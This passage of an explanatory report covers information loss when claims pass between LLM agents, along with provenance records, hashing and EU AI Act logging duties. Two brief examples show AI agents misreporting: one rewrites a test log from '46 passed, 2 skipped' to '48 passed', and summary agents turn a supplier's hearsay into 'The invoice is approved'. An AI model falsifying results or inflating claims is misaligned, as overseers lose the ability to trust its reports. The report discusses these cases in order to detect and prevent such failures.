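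With the strong model, ordinary prose worked perfectly if the prompt told each agent to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. It used 26% fewer tokens than JSON, a format with labelled fields. With the small model, the same prose kept 96% of the facts at the first handoff but only 82% by the sixth. JSON kept 80% at the first handoff and then lost only about five points. Apparently the small model had trouble putting facts into JSON but could copy existing JSON fairly easily.

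Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In chains of the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. Three handoffs later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in chains without the swap. The error did no detectable harm to the other 11 facts, but no format corrected it. This was a hard test, because nothing else in the message could have revealed the mistake.

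Zeng thinks that messages degrade when agents have to transform them or when the model is weak. That fits the library story, since asking for "the important parts" encourages every agent to leave something out. But the two experiments also used different models and texts, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the request mattered.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, repeats an earlier telephone game with 15 agents. The game's prompt told the agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. The agents in the earlier experiment therefore relayed the message accurately at least partly because they were told to.

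The replication measured how similar each message was in meaning to the original, which is a coarse measure. In the library chains, similarity was still about 0.78 (1 is identical) after two-thirds of the details had been lost, so a similarity score could easily miss the loss of a single word such as "may".

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A strong model with clear instructions can relay facts well, while a weak model, or one asked for highlights, loses many of them. Zeng tested names, quantities, deadlines and similar facts but not expressions of uncertainty, so it remains unclear whether instructions to be accurate also preserve those. It seems safer for a prompt to list hedges among the things an agent must copy exactly.

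### Why a summary of a summary loses more

Agents often hand over work before anyone understands the problem. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small games whose rules the players had to discover. In one version, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters.

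All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in a chain of agents than as a single agent. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth game. The notes were long enough in principle, because the games' designer had fitted all the rules into 300 characters. When given the designer's note, the weakest model won almost every time.

Liu then let each writer read the full record of all earlier games, while the next player still received only the short note. In the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to mark what it had verified didn't help. The likely reason is that an agent leaves out observations it can't explain, so a later agent that could have made sense of them never sees them.

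At the dairy, a technician might mention a leaking sink in the same email. The first agent sees no connection between the leak and listeria, so it doesn't pass that detail on. When two more batches test positive the next week, the leak might explain all three results, but only someone who still has the email would know about it.

Accurate reports can also leave out what the next agent needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tested agents that had to judge compatibility from information split between them. Combining their probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, although two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly. Forwarding the underlying specifications gave the right answer in all 60. In a monitoring task, where each agent had a separate reading of the same machine, the probabilities were enough. A summary can work when the receiver only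 has to add up separate pieces of evidence, but not when it has to compare their details.

### How far the experiments apply to real pipelines

An office pipeline may have three or four handoffs rather than 100, but this helps less than it might because half the hedges in the library story were gone after one handoff. Most of the test material was invented, and agents at work can often recheck a source, which the agents in these chains could not do. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what kinds of information tend to go missing than about how much information a particular company will lose.

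A company can measure where its own pipeline loses information. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) follows facts through four stages: what the worker agents read, what they report, what the lead agent receives and what reaches the final report. The dairy could feed in 50 laboratory emails with known facts and hedges and record where any of them disappear. Reading the messages won't reveal everything, because *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) found that an upstream influence can persist without any agent restating it.

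### The chance that a claim survives

Suppose each handoff preserves a claim with probability 0.95, whatever happened at the others. The chance that it survives four handoffs is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

If each agent relayed 19 out of 20 claims correctly, almost one claim in five would be changed or lost after four handoffs. For 95% of claims to survive all four, each handoff would have to preserve about 98.7%.

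If each of four handoffs removes half of the remaining hedges, about 6% (0.5⁴) would survive. If hedges and claims disappear independently, about 94% of the originally hedged claims that reach the end would arrive without their hedge.

Real handoffs are unlikely to be independent. In the library chains, most of what survived the first 20 handoffs also survived the later ones, and in most formats Zeng's strong model lost facts mainly at the first step. Applying the first handoff's loss rate to every later handoff could therefore make the pipeline look less reliable than it is. The 81% is also only the chance that the claim arrives intact, and a batch number that the laboratory got wrong has the same chance of arriving intact.

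### Three reports or one report three times

Suppose the dairy's quick test comes back positive for 90% of contaminated batches and 10% of clean ones. A positive result is then nine times likelier if the batch is contaminated. Before the test, the manager thought there was a 20% chance of contamination, which is odds of 1 to 4. The result multiplies the odds by nine:

1/4 × 9 = 9/4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

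Three independent positive tests would multiply the odds by nine three times, giving 729 to 4, or over 99%.

Suppose instead that the stock, shipping and customer service agents each tell the manager that batch 7 tested positive, but all three got this from the same email. The second and third messages don't change the odds, just as running the detective's chatbot again on the same notes didn't. The probability is still 69%, but a manager who counted each message as separate evidence would think it was over 99%. With the 90% threshold that Ruth's office used, that mistake alone would lead the manager to act when the evidence only justified investigating.

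Some reports are only partly independent. If three machines test the same swab, they share any fault in the swab but not one another's breakdowns. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases. If the errors are normally distributed, with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between them, *k* sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With three sources, this gives 3 if ρ is 0, and 1 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the three are worth 1.5. As a rough guide for the dairy, 1.5 reports would multiply the odds by 9^1.5, or 27, and raise the probability to about 87%. The formula isn't exact for tests that return only positive or negative.

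Language models can make the manager's mistake too. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of them after one news report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. Phi4, also a small model, accepted 21% and 90%. A note explaining that the copies were reprints of one story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero but made no significant difference to the two small models. All of these models are well behind the current leaders, which may do better.

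Removing the copies before the model receives them worked better for the small models. In a test with 15,084 real articles carrying inserted claims, Metales and colleagues gave phi4 only one report from each detected group of copies. It then accepted 9% of the false claims spread by copying, down from at least 57%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Rewording makes copies harder to find. Three models each rewrote 200 articles, and a detector based on similar text caught none of the rewrites, so an agent that paraphrases its source also hides that the claim is copied.

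Shao and colleagues tested the simple fix of telling the receiving agent to count each source once. They used 2,976 artificial cases where they could calculate the correct probability, each with two sources that gave three reports apiece. When reports from the same source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and their answers got worse because they threw away useful evidence. GPT-6 Luna often failed to follow it, yet its answers improved. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers got worse when the reports erred independently and improved when they were exact copies. Choosing how to count reports therefore requires first working out how they depend on each other.

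### Working rules for a pipeline

Agents should pass the original along with the summary. The agent that updates the dairy's stock system should be able to read the laboratory's email, and any new summary should be written from the email instead of the last summary. If the email is too long to include, a link will do, as long as the receiving agent has permission to open it.

Agents should keep hedges attached to the claims they qualify. If the next agent receives only a general warning that "some results are provisional", or a "confidence: 0.6" that isn't tied to a claim, it can't tell which results are in doubt. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out that an uncertainty value can remain after a handoff but lose its link to what it describes. The stock system should have an "awaiting retest" status, so that the doubt is recorded in the same field as the claim.

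A pipeline should count the sources behind a claim rather than the messages repeating it, so it should check what each agent relied on before their agreement raises anyone's confidence. Agents that share a model or search tool are also less independent, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether research agents make a similar error by treating repeated mentions of a claim as independent first-hand support.

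Someone should check a claim at its source before it leads to an irreversible action. Asking the stock agent to confirm that batch 7 is contaminated would only return the same database field, so someone has to open the email or call the laboratory. The software should block the destruction order until that has happened, because an instruction to stop can weaken as agents relay it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a summary can turn a firm instruction to stop into a caveat.

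### What the checks cost and when to do less

Passing on the original gives every agent more to read, which costs money and can cause mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off between the burden of a full record and the loss from starting with a summary. Liu recommends storing the record separately and giving it only to whoever writes the next summary. That still takes computation, because in a chain of eight agents where each adds one record, the writers would read 36 records in total instead of eight. The extra reading hardly matters for a short email, but it might for a month-long investigation.

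Instructing agents to be precise adds few tokens to their messages. In Zeng's tests with the strong model, the prose that kept every fact averaged 143 tokens per message, eight more than the shortest format.

A person's time usually costs more, so it should be spent where a mistake would be expensive. If the chance of contamination is 69%, there is a 31% chance that the dairy is about to destroy good cheese. For a batch worth £40,000, the expected loss is about £12,300, which easily justifies a phone call and probably a few days of cold storage while the laboratory retests.

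The agent doesn't need that call to put the batch on hold. A summary is enough, because the dairy can release the cheese later if the retest is negative. But a summary would not be enough to release a batch that someone had marked "safe", because nobody can undo an infection.

A lighter check is also reasonable when a strong model makes only one or two handoffs and any error will show up soon and do little harm, as when an agent sorts incoming mail. The dairy could then compare a random sample of messages with their originals. If 5% of messages contain an error, carefully checking 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

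## Specifying the provenance a claim must carry

The dairy's manager can tell that three warnings about batch 7 came from one laboratory email only if each warning carries its provenance, which is a record of the claim's source, what happened to it on the way, and who or what handled it. The questions asked in hearsay law about an absent speaker make a good checklist for this record.

### The fields and the questions they answer

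| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original source and exact passage | Who or what first made this claim, and in what words? |
| Time of the observation and of the statement | Did the source have time to forget, or to hear other accounts? |
| Model and version | Which system handled the claim, and can anyone still test it? |
| Prompt and tools | Did the instructions suggest the answer, and what could the system look up? |
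| Each transformation | What did each person or system change, add or leave out? |
| Stated uncertainty | How sure was the source, and about what? |
| Person who adopted the claim | Who checked it, and will they answer for it? |
| Location of the originals | Where can someone who doubts the claim check it? |

The exact passage is more useful than the name of the document, especially when the document is as long as Ruth's file.

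Blank fields are ambiguous. If the uncertainty field is empty, for example, a reader can't tell whether the laboratory was sure of its result or an agent left out the laboratory's doubts. The field should contain either the source's own words about its uncertainty or one of two entries, "none stated" or "unknown".

The provenance should name the person who adopted the claim, not just a department. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* discusses European rules on human oversight and warns that an organisational chart "is not an oversight control". It recommends documenting a named reviewer, what that person has authority to decide, and what should make them step in.

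### Showing that a record has not changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code whatever the file's size. Changing "£8,200" to "£8,300" in the supplier's email would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

The company that received the email can calculate its hash on arrival and store the hash somewhere else. If a dispute arises a year later, it can calculate the hash of the archived email and compare the two. If they match, the email has not changed since the first calculation, unless someone replaced both the email and the stored hash. A match does not show what happened before the first calculation.

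A digital signature makes that harder. The company keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Its software signs the hash with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that hash. An outside service can add a signed time stamp, so the company can't create a record today and date it last month. None of this helps if someone steals the secret key.

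An append-only log lets software add entries but not alter old ones. One way to expose tampering is to include the previous entry's hash in each new calculation:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If an agent changes "46 passed, 2 skipped" to "48 passed" in the log of its software tests, the hash of that entry no longer matches, nor does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The chain still can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

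### Describing a claim's history

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives different programs a common way to describe provenance. Its three main building blocks are entities, activities and agents. Entities include the supplier's email and the first agent's summary. Activities are what happens to entities, such as summarising. Agents, in PROV's sense, are the people, organisations or software responsible. The summarising activity used the email and generated the summary, so a program can follow those links backwards from "The invoice is approved". But *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) points out that PROV does not specify how far to trust what the program finds.

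Content Credentials are a signed form of provenance for images, video, documents and other files. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and works roughly as follows:

1. The software that creates a file writes statements about it, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It calculates hashes of those statements and of the file's contents, and signs them together.
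3. It attaches the signed package to the file.
4. If another program edits the file, that program adds its own package. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specifies that the earlier provenance stays in place.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hashes, checks the signatures and looks for each signer on a list of trusted ones.

The signatures rely on X.509 certificates, an older standard that websites also use to prove their identity. C2PA (2025) says it preferred established technology so that existing systems could adopt the credentials easily.

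Content Credentials suit whole files better than single sentences. If a clerk copies one line from a signed PDF into a chat message, the line arrives without its credentials. A pipeline that passes sentences between agents therefore needs to attach a record to each claim.

### Certifying electronic records for court

Since 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) have let a party authenticate electronic evidence with a qualified person's certificate. The drafters' note, published by U.S. Courts, mentions the expense and inconvenience of calling a witness instead.

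Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. According to Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, the party must give the other side reasonable written notice, along with the record and the certificate, before using them. The certificate can't just state conclusions. In LexBlog's example of a computer's record that someone plugged in a USB drive, the certificate would have to describe how the operating system records such connections, why that process is accurate and how the printout reflects what the computer stored.

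Rule 902(14) covers data that someone has copied from a device or file. The certificate describes how they confirmed that the copy is exact, usually by comparing hashes. According to JD Supra, a copy qualifies if its hash is identical to the original's.

For the invoice, a technician could certify a copy of the supplier's email under Rule 902(14) and the log entry containing the second agent's message under Rule 902(13). The technician can certify that the log accurately records what the agent wrote, but this is not evidence that anyone approved the invoice.

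Other provenance techniques have the same limit. C2PA states that its credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is true. They show only that the data is well-formed and has not been tampered with, and that the signer is on a trusted list. If the supplier lied about Dana, the email could have a valid signature, a matching hash and a complete history, and the claim would still be false. A claim with no provenance may also be true. Provenance helps establish whether a claim is true indirectly, by showing the clerk that Dana is the person to ask.

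### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records for "high-risk" systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the main provision, which requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.

This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes assessing eligibility for public benefits, as well as some police and asylum work. The duty might not cover a tool that only summarises files like Ruth's, because the Act exempts some preparatory tasks.

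High-risk systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The delay came partly from missing technical standards, which would show companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

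Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both articles also require the retention period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", though other laws, especially on data protection, can override both. Someone who loses a benefit may still be appealing after a year, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months could destroy evidence both sides need.

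The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes some facial recognition. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. In a case like Cole's, the log would show which picture was used and which officer checked the match, but Article 12 does not expressly require a list of the other near matches. When the system works from recorded material, like the petrol station's footage, Article 26 will also stop police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on such a match.

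Even a complete log of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss what went wrong between people and AI. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. A log might show that a clerk clicked "pay" without showing that she thought Marketing was responsible for approving invoices.

Since August 2, 2026, providers have had a separate duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The deadline for older systems passed on December 2. Such a mark shows that AI produced a sentence, but not where the claim in it came from. In June, the European Union published a voluntary code on how to comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, under the code logging suits text better than fingerprinting does but is not enough by itself.

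Preparing payments to suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so the company in the invoice example would have to decide for itself to keep a record.

### Whether passing on the record helps

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (November 2026) tested what happens when agents pass on a record with each claim. They took claims from a fact-checking collection, choosing ones that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim went through five agents, and each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next but had nothing to verify the claim with.

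In one version, the agents received only the previous agent's text. In the other, they received a structured record with the claim, whether evidence supported it, its source, the evidence, and the history of its handoffs. Cao and Dou tested chains that used one model throughout and a chain of five different models.

| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original, one model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
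| Same meaning as the original, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicted the original, five different models | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Average share of the output that was unsupported additions, five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% |

These differences are large, but Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, so it is unclear which part caused them. The agents with the record had to fill in a form with a space for the claim, which may have encouraged them to copy it. A plain instruction to copy the claim exactly might have worked nearly as well, since prose with precise instructions preserved every fact in Zeng's relay tests with a strong model.

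The five models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Another model judged whether the meaning had changed. Much of the text-only loss in the mixed chain came when Mistral 7B took over from Llama, where the share of claims with the original meaning fell from 79% to 42%. The models always worked in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether Mistral was worse than the others or received text that was already harder to summarise.

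The agents did not always preserve the record. Mistral returned a complete and correct one only 65% of the time. The next model did so 99.9% of the time, but Cao and Dou compared its output with the record supplied at that stage, so this doesn't show that the provenance survived the whole chain. Ordinary software should therefore carry the source, times and earlier wording from one agent to the next, and the model should write only its new text. This also prevents a model from inventing a source to fill an empty field.

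### Grading everyone who handled the claim

A full history is more useful to someone who knows how reliable each handler is. In July 2026, Raja proposed a system modelled on the study of hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. After his death in 632, these reports passed from person to person, and some were mistaken or invented. Over several centuries, Muslim scholars developed a method for judging them. They expected each report to come with its *isnād*, the list of everyone who had passed it on, and graded those people for honesty and accuracy. They rated a chain by its weakest member, gave more weight to reports that arrived through independent chains, and examined the content separately.

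In Raja's version, the transmitters include sources, AI models, text-extraction programs and people. Each gets a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade. If a step is missing from the history, the chain counts as weak.

The system then combines the chain's grade with a check for contradictions. If every transmitter is reliable, it uses the claim when nothing contradicts it and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. It quarantines a contradicted claim from a weak chain, and rejects any claim that a rejected transmitter has handled.

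Raja compares the weakest-link rule to Rule 805 on hearsay within hearsay. However, the weakest-link rule can overstate the reliability of long chains, because small losses at each handoff add up.

Raja tested parts of the system on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, after corrupting some of them, for example by changing digits or flipping signs. The system blocked all 4,057 test claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter. But that transmitter had corrupted only about 15% of the claims it handled, so the system blocked several good claims for every bad one.

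The system also used audits to work out suitable grades for three of four transmitters. It never graded the worst one, a text extractor that corrupted 18% of its claims. Raja says this extractor appeared too rarely in the audit data, but that is hard to reconcile with the design, since Raja assigned extractors to claims uniformly at random.

The larger problem was that the system released only 4.8% of claims in the main comparison, though none of those were corrupted, and no more than 10% under other settings. Its contradiction checker mostly compared words and could not judge most textbook sentences. Raja therefore couldn't compare the system with a simpler one at a useful release rate, and has not demonstrated it in live use. The test shows that software can keep and apply such grades, but not that an office would make better decisions with them.

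An office that adopts grading also needs to retest its tools on a schedule, because a vendor can change a hosted model without changing its version name, leaving its grade out of date.

### Forgery, privacy, trade secrets and cost

Hashes and signatures protect a record only once they exist, so software should create them as each step happens, not when a dispute begins. Even then, a dishonest employee can enter a false source and sign the result. A missing step should lower confidence in the claim but not count as proof of fraud, because software faults can also cause gaps.

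Investigators can sometimes recover records that an organisation failed to keep. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three programs that run language models on a user's own computer and found readable prompt histories and usage logs. If the detective had used such a program, Cole's lawyer might be able to get the exact question the detective typed. But the detective could have edited or deleted the prompt history before anyone copied it, and a matching hash would show only that the copy was identical to the file at the time of copying.

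Prompt histories can also contain medical, financial and other private details, often from people who thought nobody else would read them. Murtuza warns investigators to stay within the limits of their warrant. An office can reduce the risk by passing agents a link and the relevant sentence, and letting only authorised people open the full document.

Replacing private information with its hash protects it less than it seems to, because someone who suspects that a hash stands for Ruth's name can hash "Ruth" and compare. Adding a long secret number to the name before hashing prevents this. The personal documents themselves should stay outside the append-only log so that the office can delete them when the law requires.

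Vendors may object that a prompt or a model's settings are trade secrets. A vendor could keep the prompt private and put only a hash of it in the record. If a court later ordered confidential disclosure, the hash would show whether the vendor had produced the same prompt. In a similar compromise, the European Union lets companies under investigation see the regulator's file, on negotiated terms that protect business secrets. This doesn't give someone like Ruth any access, so a public agency should make sure its contract with the vendor does.

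Storage is probably the smallest burden. Raja expects most chains to have three to five links but has not measured the storage they would need. If a record takes 2 kilobytes, a million records need only 2 gigabytes. Human checking is a far larger burden. Each month, a clerk who spent three minutes on each of 10,000 invoices would need 500 hours.

### A complete record for the invoice

With invented times and system names, the record for "The invoice is approved" might look like this.

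| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original source | Supplier's email to the accounts office |
| Exact passage | "Dana in your marketing team has been through the figures and was happy with them." |
| Time of the observation | Unknown, because the supplier gave no date for Dana's check |
| Time of the statement | November 2, 09:14 |
| Models and versions | Summary agent: Model A, version 3.1. Payment agent: Model B, version 2.4 |
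| Prompts | Summary agent: "Summarise this email for accounts." Payment agent: "List the invoices that are ready to pay." |
| Tools | The payment agent could search the purchasing system, but its log contains no search |
| First transformation, 09:15 | "Dana … was happy with them" became "Marketing has confirmed the figures", without the supplier as the source |
| Second transformation, 10:02 | "Marketing has confirmed the figures" became "The invoice is approved" |
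| Stated uncertainty | None stated, but the supplier was reporting Dana's view second-hand |
| Person who adopted the claim | Nobody |
| Location of the originals | Email and attachment in the mail archive, with their hashes. Agent logs on a server that the agents can't edit |

The clerk no longer has to work backwards through the messages. She can see that "approved" first appeared at 10:02 and that the payment agent had not looked for a manager's sign-off.

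She calls Dana, who confirms the figures but has no authority to approve payment. A manager then approves the invoice in the purchasing system at 14:30. The clerk should record the approval as a new claim with its own source, time and responsible person, and leave the old record unchanged as evidence of the agents' mistake.

### Three levels of requirement

The levels below are a proposal based on the evidence about AI-relayed claims, and no existing law sets them out. The level a claim needs depends on what someone intends to do with it, so the same claim can need a fuller record for one action than for another.

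| Level | Examples | Minimum record | Before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Sorting mail, putting a batch of cheese on hold | A link to the source, the time, and the model and version | No individual check, but someone later compares a random sample with the originals |
| Contestable | Stopping Ruth's benefits, refusing an insurance claim, paying a regular supplier | Every field, kept until the time for a challenge has passed | A named person compares the claim with the exact passage, and anyone it could harm can see both and reply |
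| Irreversible | Destroying the cheese, releasing a batch as safe | Every field, with hashes of the originals and a log that the agents can't edit | A named person checks the source and looks for independent support, and software blocks the action until they have finished |

Paying an invoice is usually contestable, because the company can recover an overpayment from a supplier it knows. If the email also asks the company to use a new bank account, the payment belongs at the irreversible level, because the company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The clerk should then confirm the account by calling a number she already had, not one from the email.

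An office under pressure to save time may describe too many decisions as low-stakes. Senior officials should therefore assign the levels in advance, and move a type of decision to a higher level if the samples contain frequent errors or many people complain. They should also consider the total harm, because wrongly delaying one letter does little damage, but the same error across 100,000 letters could leave thousands of people without an appointment.

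If a claim arrives without the record its level requires, the office can still use it for a less serious action, such as putting batch 7 on hold.
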